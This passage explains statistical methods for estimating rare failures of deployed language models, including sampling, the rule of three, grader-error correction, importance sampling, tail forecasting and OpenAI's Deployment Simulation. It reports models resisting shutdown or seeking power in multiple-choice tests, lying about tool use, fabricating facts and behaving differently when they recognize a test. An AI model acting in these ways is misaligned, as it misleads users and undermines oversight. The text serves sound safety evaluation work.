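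The design effect measures the cost of this overlap:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of conversations per configuration. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between configurations. At 100 conversations per configuration and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the variance of the estimate is almost six times what it would be with the same number of independent conversations. Ten thousand conversations spread over 100 configurations therefore give an estimate about as precise as 1,700 independent conversations would.

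More conversations with the same configuration soon add little information about the whole population. If *ρ* is the correlation between conversations within a configuration, *m* of them provide as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.05, even a million conversations with one configuration provide no more information than 20 independent ones.

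Design effects can be large in tests of language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models mention individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.9. The 2,400 answers therefore provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Qiu tested a model on math problems made by varying the details of fixed templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 with ten problems from each of ten templates. When 95% intervals ignored the templates, they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Tasks from the same programming project were much less alike than problems from the same template, with a correlation of about 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, gave only as much precision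 as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

Rare failures usually have a much lower correlation than in these examples. When failures are rare, *ρ* is close to the failure rate of the configuration that produced each failure, averaged over all failures, minus the overall failure rate. A correlation of 0.05 therefore implies that a typical failure comes from a configuration that fails in about 5% of its conversations, which would be a badly broken application. In the invented month, the worst configuration fails in 0.02% of conversations, and the correlation is about 0.00006. At 100 conversations per configuration, the design effect is only 1.006.

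The overlap still matters, because rare failures require far more conversations. At 100,000 conversations per configuration, the design effect in the same month would be about 7. The invented month gives all small deployments the same failure rate, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that 1% of them fail in 1% of their conversations and the rest never fail. The group's total doesn't change, but the correlation rises to about 0.004, and 1,000 conversations per configuration would already give a design effect of 4.9.

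If setting up a configuration costs *C* and each conversation costs *c*, the number of conversations per configuration that gives the most precision for the money is

*m* = √[(*C* / *c*) × (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*]

When setup costs as much as 100 conversations, this comes to about 44 conversations per configuration at a correlation of 0.05, about 160 at 0.004 and about 1,300 at 0.00006. The evaluator then tests as many configurations as the budget allows. With logs, setup costs almost nothing, so it is best to sample as many configurations as possible and take one or very few conversations from each.

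### What untested traffic could add

An evaluator with little time might test only the largest configurations. In the invented month, these are the default, the companion app and the forty mid-size apps. These 42 configurations account for 85% of traffic and 2,400 failures in total.

The other 15 million conversations could add almost any number. If they failed at the default's rate of 1 per 100,000, they would add 150 failures. At 100 per 100,000, they would add 15,000, and the total would be more than seven times what the evaluator found. The general bound is

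total failures ≤ failures in tested traffic + untested traffic × highest plausible failure rate

The tests can't establish the highest plausible rate, because operators of small deployments may write worse instructions or have different users. Weighting can't help either, because the Horvitz–Thompson sum leaves out any conversation that had no chance of selection. Qiu had the same problem when drawing all 40 tasks from a single project. Only three of the 12 projects had enough tasks for this, so no weighting of the sample could give an unbiased score for the full benchmark.

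Even a small random sample of the remaining traffic narrows the range considerably. In 30,000 conversations from small deployments, an evaluator would expect about 30 failures if the rate were 100 per 100,000, and about three if it were 10 per 100,000. The evaluator could therefore easily tell whether small deployments had added roughly 15,000 failures or 1,500. For conversations that the provider can't read, such as many of those with models sold through cloud companies, an evaluator may have only the bound.

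### Estimating small deployments jointly

A random sample can estimate the total harm from small deployments without estimating any one deployment's harm well. But a provider also needs individual estimates to decide which operators to contact, and each small deployment has too few conversations for a reliable one. With 750 conversations a month, a deployment's observed rate is either zero or at least 133 per 100,000, and neither is likely to be close to its true rate.

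Statisticians have the same problem when a national survey includes only a few people from each county. One solution, called partial pooling, is to "borrow strength" from similar areas, as *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) describes. Each county's estimate falls between its own rate and the group average, and the more data the county has, the closer the estimate is to its own rate.

Suppose small deployments average 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the standard deviation of their true rates is also 10. A standard model then gives

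estimated rate = (failures + 1) / (conversations + 10,000)

The evaluator treats each deployment as if it had already produced one failure in 10,000 conversations before testing. This starting point reflects the average and spread of failure rates, which the evaluator estimates from all the deployments together.

| Conversations | Failures | Observed rate per 100,000 | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
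| 750 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 750 | 1 | 133 | 19 |
| 750 | 3 | 400 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

The model correctly pulls the third row's estimate toward the average, because even if all 20,000 deployments were equally safe, about one of them would have three or more failures in a month by chance. But that deployment could also be a tool for fraud, and then an estimate of 37 would hide a serious problem. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) handles such cases by letting a small proportion of areas come from a much wider distribution, so that its model pulls real outliers less toward the average.

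Partial pooling can also mislead an evaluator who ranks deployments. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, studied this with a model based on radon measurements from homes in 274 American counties. They gave the counties true levels unrelated to the number of homes measured. Counties with fewer than about six measurements appeared far too often among the highest observed averages, but too rarely among the highest estimates after partial pooling. In the table above, the busy deployment likewise has by far the highest pooled rate, although the third row's observed rate is four times as high.

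To avoid both errors, Gelman and Price suggest drawing many complete sets of plausible true rates from the statistical model and checking how often each unit ranks among the highest. A deployment with little data would appear near the top in some draws and not in others, which correctly reflects the uncertainty about how safe it is.

The analysis assumes that a deployment's true failure rate is unrelated to how much data it has. If busier deployments fail more or less often than quiet ones, pulling all the estimates toward one average would bias them, so the statistical model should also include traffic and type of application.

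AI evaluators have begun to use such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested groups. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools results within related kinds of task, then weights them by expected use, as in Musa's operational profile. An evaluator could do the same with types of application.

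### A working system at Pinterest

Pinterest, a site where people share images and videos, uses many of these methods every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that had been running for over a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views on a given day that went to content violating a particular policy:

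prevalence = Σ *CⱼYⱼ* / Σ *Cⱼ*

Here *Cⱼ* is the number of views of item *j*, and *Yⱼ* is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if not. This is a traffic-weighted rate, with views in place of conversations.

Each day the system draws items with probability proportional to

*wⱼ* = *Cⱼ* × (*sⱼ* + *ε*)

The risk score, *sⱼ*, comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. Popular items and items with high risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but the score does not determine whether an item counts as a violation. The small constant *ε* keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero.

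The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, a close relative of Horvitz–Thompson for draws that allow repeats, then removes the effect of the uneven chances. It divides each sampled item's views by the item's draw probability *pⱼ*, adds up the results for violating items, and divides by the same sum over all sampled items:

estimated prevalence = Σ(*CⱼYⱼ* / *pⱼ*) / Σ(*Cⱼ* / *pⱼ*)

If the score doubles an item's chance of selection, each draw of that item counts half as much. An outdated score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In simulations where the score became much worse at separating violations from other content, the confidence interval widened by 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3%.

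With the same number of labels, sampling by risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations to a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

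A language model labels each sampled item, using instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it keeps sending a random part of the daily sample to people to check. Dobi and colleagues report that this approach costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone. The labeling model's errors still matter a lot when violations are rare.

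The system reports each day's prevalence with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the variation in the sample's weighted results. It labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each of the three example policy areas, enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5% of the average. The system also records how each item's views divide by country, part of the site and age of content, so one sample provides estimates for each of these groups. An AI provider could similarly break down one sample by type of application and language.

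The system would be harder to apply at an AI provider than at Pinterest. A post stays the same each time someone sees it, so one label covers all its views, but an application can answer well in one conversation and badly in the next. Pinterest also has records of all its views, but an AI provider can't read some of its customers' conversations. AI failures may also be very rare. At the failure rate in the invented month, a margin of ±8% would require about 600 observed failures, or about 15 million uniformly drawn conversations. If a risk score made failures 11 times as common in the sample, finding 600 would still take about 1.4 million conversations.

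Pinterest doesn't disclose what share of its views goes to sensitive violating content or how accurate its models are for each policy. Dobi and colleagues report improvements only as ratios and call the policy areas A, B and C. They fully specify their simulation, which outside researchers can use to check the method.

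## How can failures too rare to show up in a test be estimated?

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on an application's plausible failure rate. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

It takes two lines to derive. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

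(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

The second line uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small.

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 tests on the companion app from the invented month and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000. The app has 5 million conversations a month, so the result is compatible with up to 1,500 failures a month. In the example, the app actually fails 20 times per 100,000 conversations, or 1,000 times a month, and 10,000 tests would find no failures about 13.5% of the time. To lower the bound to 1 per 100,000, the evaluator would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

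Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require companies to use the rule of three, including for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. The resulting bound may be far above the real rate. A side effect absent from a trial of 300 people gets an upper bound of 1 in 100 even if it affects only one person in a million.

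### Bounds for many small deployments

Adding up separate bounds makes this exaggeration much worse. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests on each of the 20,000 small deployments and finds no failures in all 2 million tests. The upper bound on each deployment's failure rate is 3%, and if every deployment failed that often, their 15 million monthly conversations would contain 450,000 failures. But they can't plausibly all be at their upper bounds. Pooling the tests gives a bound of 3 in 2 million, or about 23 failures a month for the whole group.

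The pooled bound assumes the tests are spread in proportion to traffic. It is somewhat too low because conversations with the same configuration are partly redundant. Neither bound is valid if the test conversations are easier than real ones.

The bound also rises if evaluators need to see a failure several times before they recognize it. Williams and colleagues searched a sample of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed in advance. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.4 per 100,000 conversations for any particular kind that never appeared. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With those assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000.

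That threshold is low enough to be useful, but it is not far below the rates of known failures. Of the 20 categories they tracked in GPT-5.4, one occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 replies, and a new problem that rare could have escaped the audit. Some failures are much rarer. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is a little under 10%). A model with 100 million conversations a month would produce about ten such failures a month.

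### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

In 1993, two separate papers on software reliability, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability that people want from the most critical software. The usual example is a flight-control system that should fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

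Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that if engineers start with no view about a program's failure rate and it then runs for some number of hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for that many hours again without failing. On the same assumption, a companion app that has had 10,000 conversations without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000, and about a 0.2% chance of getting through the next 5 million.

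Combining safeguards doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 conversations and a filter misses one harmful reply in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates to get one failure in a million conversations is valid only if the model and the filter fail independently, and the replies that the model gets wrong may be the same ones that the filter tends to miss. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to running several independently written versions of a program side by side. Engineers would have to show that the versions don't fail together, and testing can't show that at such low rates.

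AI providers have one advantage over aircraft makers because a popular model can have 100 million conversations in a month. If a provider could grade them all, it could measure failure rates of a few per million quite well. But it would learn the rates only after release and have to start again with each new model. It would also need a grader that almost never makes mistakes.

### When most of the flags are false

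Suppose 3.9 of every 100,000 conversations contain a failure, as in the invented month, and a grading model flags all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it flags the 3.9 real failures and about 100 harmless conversations, so about 96% of its flags are false. An evaluator who counted flags would report 104 failures per 100,000 conversations, about 27 times the real rate.

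Two numbers describe such a grader. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. If the true failure rate is *π*, the share of all conversations that it flags is

*f* = *π* × *Se* + (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*π* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

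For example, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would flag 103.5 of every 100,000 conversations in the invented month. Subtracting the 100 expected false flags leaves 3.5. Dividing by 0.899 to allow for missed failures gives the true rate of 3.9.

### When the correction breaks down

The calculation worked because the evaluator knew the grader's false-positive rate exactly. A small error in that rate ruins the result:

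| False-positive rate the evaluator assumes | Corrected failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 15.0 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 3.9 |
| 0.11% | −7.2 |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the formula gives a negative failure rate, which is meaningless, whenever the share of cases flagged is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. Evaluators usually replace a negative result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, did this whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. This is sensible for a common outcome, but for rare failures it can make a very uncertain estimate look like a perfect score.

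To measure a grader's false-positive rate, people have to check its decisions on conversations they know are harmless. The study of review comments used 94 dissimilar pairs, and the model got three wrong. Even if it had made no mistakes, its false-positive rate could have been as high as 3.2%, by the rule of three. In the invented month, measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 1 per 100,000 would require checking about 38 million harmless conversations, and an evaluator who could check that many could count the failures directly.

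A more practical approach is to have people or a stronger model review every flag. In a million conversations, the grader in the example would raise about 1,035 flags, of which 35 would be real failures. That is few enough to review, and the review would remove the false positives. It wouldn't find the four failures that the grader missed among the almost 999,000 unflagged conversations.

Good graders can achieve a lower false-positive rate than the 0.1% in these examples. Williams and colleagues' grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for self-harm, so its false-positive rate would be only 0.0037% even if every flag were false. But the low total isn't enough to tell how many of the flags were correct, so the rarest categories in such measurements are the least certain.

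Missed failures cause the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI grader of agents that handle customers' transactions over several messages. The grader recognized only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in the study's main batch it flagged nothing. The correction can't recover a failure rate from zero flags, but evaluators can still adjust the rule of three if they know the grader's sensitivity. For a grader that catches one failure in five, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 15/*n*. For the companion app, 10,000 tests without a flag would be compatible with up to 7,500 failures a month.

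Reusing a grader's error rates in different settings is risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined the effect of measuring a grader's accuracy on one model's answers and applying the result to another's. The correction for grader error divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On a set of biology questions, this value was 0.38 for one grader on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by a number that small greatly magnifies any error. In one comparison, reusing the same error rates produced a confident but wrong ranking of the models.

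Fiedler compared models rather than configurations, but differences between operators' applications could cause the same problem. A grader that is accurate on the bank's conversations may mistake a fictional stabbing in the smuggler captain's port for a real threat. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the bank's conversations and 0.2% of the captain's, using the bank's figure for both would overstate the captain's failure rate by about 100 per 100,000 conversations. Evaluators therefore need to check a grader separately on each major type of application.

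### Asking the same question many times

The tests described so far count each conversation as a pass or a fail. But a language model's replies are usually partly random, so the same request can get a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. An evaluator therefore learns more by estimating each request's probability of failure than by recording a single pass or fail.

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models with openly available weights. They first took one reply to each request, always choosing the likeliest next word, and then 10,000 replies with random variation:

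| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe with one reply per request, but after 10,000 replies per request, Llama has given a harmful answer to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4.

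*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrowed this approach from electronics, where engineers stress components to reveal faults sooner. The study used 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. With three replies per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 for safety and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 replies per prompt, their failure rates were about 7,800 and 19,500 per 100,000.

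These are benchmark failure rates, since nearly all real conversations are less risky than these prompts. They also depend heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 1,262 | 5,361 | 4.2 |
| Also replies that don't clearly refuse | 1,715 | 19,504 | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent replies | 7,821 | 19,504 | 2.5 |

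Most of Gemma's failures were replies that didn't clearly refuse, a label the grader applied even to safe or academic answers without an explicit refusal. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. An evaluator estimating harm would probably use the first row, where the rates are much lower but Gemma still fails about four times as often as GPT-OSS.

The number of replies per prompt can't explain the whole gap between the high scores and the high failure rates. Suppose each of 90 prompts fails 8% of the time. Three replies to each would produce about 22 failures in 270 replies, which correctly suggests a rate of about 8%. But the number of replies does affect how many prompts look perfectly safe. About 78% of the prompts would have no failures in three replies, while almost all would fail at least once in 100 replies.

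Applying the benchmark's scoring to the 100-reply results gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, well below their scores with three replies. Some other difference between the two tests probably explains the gap, since more replies shouldn't change an average score much. Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), another version of the study, also found large differences between models with only three replies. One model failed about 32% of the time and the other three between 7% and 11%.

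Repeated sampling is therefore most useful for finding requests that fail occasionally. With the same budget, sampling one reply to each of a larger number of requests is usually a better way to estimate an application's overall failure rate, because replies to the same request are partly redundant. Broadwater's method assumes that each reply is an independent trial and that the chosen prompts represent the use in question. Both versions varied the prompts and the randomness of the replies, but not the system prompt.

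### Sampling from a less safe version

Ten thousand replies per request is too many for most evaluators. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They drew replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which produces harmful replies much more often, and then corrected for the difference:

failure probability ≈ (1 / *k*) × Σ *hⱼ* × *P*(*xⱼ*) / *Q*(*xⱼ*)

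The sum runs over *k* sampled replies, and *hⱼ* is 1 if reply *xⱼ* is harmful and 0 if not. *P* is the probability that the original model would produce that exact reply, and *Q* is the probability that the less safe version would. As in stratified sampling, a failure that was more likely to enter the sample counts for less.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 tries, and the less safe version does so half the time. In 500 replies from the less safe version, about 250 are harmful. Each of these is on average 5,000 times less likely under the original, so the estimate is (250 / 5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Had the evaluator drawn the 500 replies from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failure, and the rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 3/500, which is 60 times the real probability.

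In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method needed only about 5% to 10% as many samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies. They tested it on the 313 harmful requests and, with two of the models, on harmless requests that might lead a model to flatter the user or make things up. The advantage over ordinary sampling was greatest for the rarest failures.

The method assumes that the less safe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful reply that the less safe version almost never gives, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally a sample will include such a reply, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. Evaluators also need access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models.

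The evidence is also weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. The comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests that had no harmful reply in 10,000 tries, because there was nothing to compare. For one such request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply at about 5 in a trillion. That could be right, but it is too small to check by ordinary sampling.

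Angell and colleagues varied the requests and their wording but did not test different operators' system prompts. The formula would also work with a system prompt, which is just more text that the model reads before replying. But it would still give the failure probability for only one request in one configuration. To get the configuration's failure rate, an evaluator would have to average over the requests its users send, and dangerous requests may be rare among them.

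### Extrapolating to larger deployments

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the effect of requests too rare to appear in a test. They estimated a failure probability for each request in a small sample, measured how quickly the highest probabilities rose as the sample grew, and extended the trend.

They first convert each request's failure probability *p* into a score:

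*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

A higher score means a higher probability of failure. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of requests that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the top end follows a straight line:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. To find the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solved for *ψ*.

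The exponent of the riskiest requests' failure probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests fail with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third twice more gives about 0.2% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who had tested only 1,000 requests could then predict that a deployment with 100,000 would probably include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

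The quantity closest to a total is what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* requests once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*)

When the individual probabilities are small, the expected number of failures is about −ln(1 − aggregate risk), where aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure. A risk of 10% corresponds to about 0.1 expected failures, and a risk of 63% to about one. A risk close to 100% could mean ten expected failures or a thousand, so an evaluator estimating total harm should add up the individual probabilities instead.

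To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 1,000 requests to predict the aggregate risk for between 10,000 and 500,000, reusing requests for the largest sizes:

| Requests in the deployment | Average error, their method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.34 | 2.59 |
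| 500,000 | 1.36 | 2.69 |
| Average over all sizes | 1.29 | 2.52 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.29 means that forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. The simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of more than 300. A forecast that could be off by a factor of 20 is a poor basis for estimating total harm, but it can still help a provider distinguish a failure it should expect within days from one it may never see.

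To save computing power, these forecasts measured the probability of one harmful sentence rather than of any harmful reply. The same information could appear in many other wordings, so the real risk was higher than predicted. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling addresses this by estimating the probability of any reply that a grader considers harmful. They also tried predicting the riskiest of a set of new requests, and their predictions were close. But they had randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test set and the new set, so the new requests were probably less surprising than real users' would be.

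Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests. A successful forecast therefore accounts for more users, but not for users who change their behavior, such as attackers who learn from failed attempts.

### From requests to system prompts

Of these researchers, only Jones and colleagues applied their method across system prompts. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, varying in tone and level of detail, for assistants in 21 fields such as sales, medicine and education. Under each prompt, they asked the same model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown or seeking more power.

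Researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to predict the highest probability of a misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. Prediction is harder and more useful when no prompt in the sample makes the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

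They also predicted what share of system prompts would make the model choose a misaligned answer, using a sample in which none did. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of more than 10,000. Predicting this share is similar to estimating how many of a provider's configurations have a problem that a test of a few hundred would miss.

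The experiment did not forecast aggregate risk across system prompts, so it doesn't produce a total number of failures. It also gave every generated prompt equal weight. An evaluator could correct for this by sampling real operators' prompts in proportion to their traffic, but the multiple-choice answers would still be a weak guide to what the model does in open conversation.

Real configurations may also vary in ways that generated ones don't. The forecast assumes that the worst configurations continue a trend visible in the sample. Prompts that one model wrote from one template may well follow such a trend, but an operator who builds a tool for fraud differs in kind from a careless one. If one configuration in 50,000 were such a tool, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 2% chance of including any, and the ten highest scores would probably contain no sign of them.

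## How well do such estimates match what happens after release?

An evaluator can check a forecast by freezing it and then measuring the same failures in real use. OpenAI has tried this with Deployment Simulation, a method that replays old conversations with a new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast is off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors are roughly ten times as large. The forecasts cover consumer use of ChatGPT, so they test the method close to the default configuration and leave out most operators' applications.

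### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each category of failure and record the share of replies that it flags. That share is the forecast.
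5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The forecast needs no conversion from a benchmark rate, because the messages already come in the proportions in which users send them.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Graders looked for 20 categories of failure, of which 11 were disallowed content and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they filed forecasts before release and revised them after improving the simulation. They looked at the real rates only after filing the revision.

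Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the forecast of harm will be too low. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

### How close the forecasts came

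Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates varied so widely that a method could score well just by distinguishing common failures from rare ones. With GPT-5.4, for example, the most common failure occurred almost 150 times as often as the rarest.

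Predicting how failure rates will change between models is harder. Williams and colleagues looked at failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of these cases. For nine categories of disallowed content, they also compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's benchmark of difficult real prompts. In these categories, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the benchmark in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the benchmark's six misses concerned extremism, where it recorded no failures for any of the models and so could not show a change.

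A simpler forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one did. Deployment Simulation did not beat this overall for GPT-5.4. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies, with totals calculated from all 20 categories:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
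| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| All 20 categories | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The real rate more than tripled, which an assumption of no change would have missed. But for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and the old rate would have been a closer estimate.

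To compare the two methods, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a score:

score = −[*f* × log *p* + (1 − *f*) × log(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *f* is the real one, and a lower score is better. The same percentage error raises the score more in a common category than in a rare one, so a few common failures can determine the result of the comparison. If the fabricated facts category were left out, the simulation would have had the better average.

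The simulation predicted the real rate more accurately than assuming no change did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed less, since assuming no change is already fairly accurate there.

For an estimate of total harm, the bottom row matters most. The forecast total was 15% too low, although some of the separate forecasts were off by much more. Errors in opposite directions partly canceled. The forecast for fabricated facts was 195 too low, for example, and the one for concealing uncertainty was 92 too high. Assuming no change gave a total 17% too low, which is hardly worse. (A reply that fails in two ways counts twice in these totals.)

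The errors in disallowed content canceled less, because eight of the eleven forecasts were too low. The forecasts totaled 222 per 100,000, while the actual total was 312. Weighting the categories by severity could also make the error larger. For example, an evaluator who considered emotional reliance especially damaging would have badly underestimated the harm, because its actual rate was three times the forecast.

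The evidence that the simulation outperforms Challenging Prompts is also weaker for exact rates than for direction. The simulation came closer in 6 of 9 categories, and the difference in average score was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as a confirmed finding because they had corrected mistakes in their data after seeing the results. Their first set of forecasts, the only one filed before release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

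### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users start to send different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This removed the difference in messages, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation.

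The gap between simulated and real conditions accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched real conditions perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. But errors from this gap sometimes canceled out the other kind of error, so removing them could make some forecasts worse.

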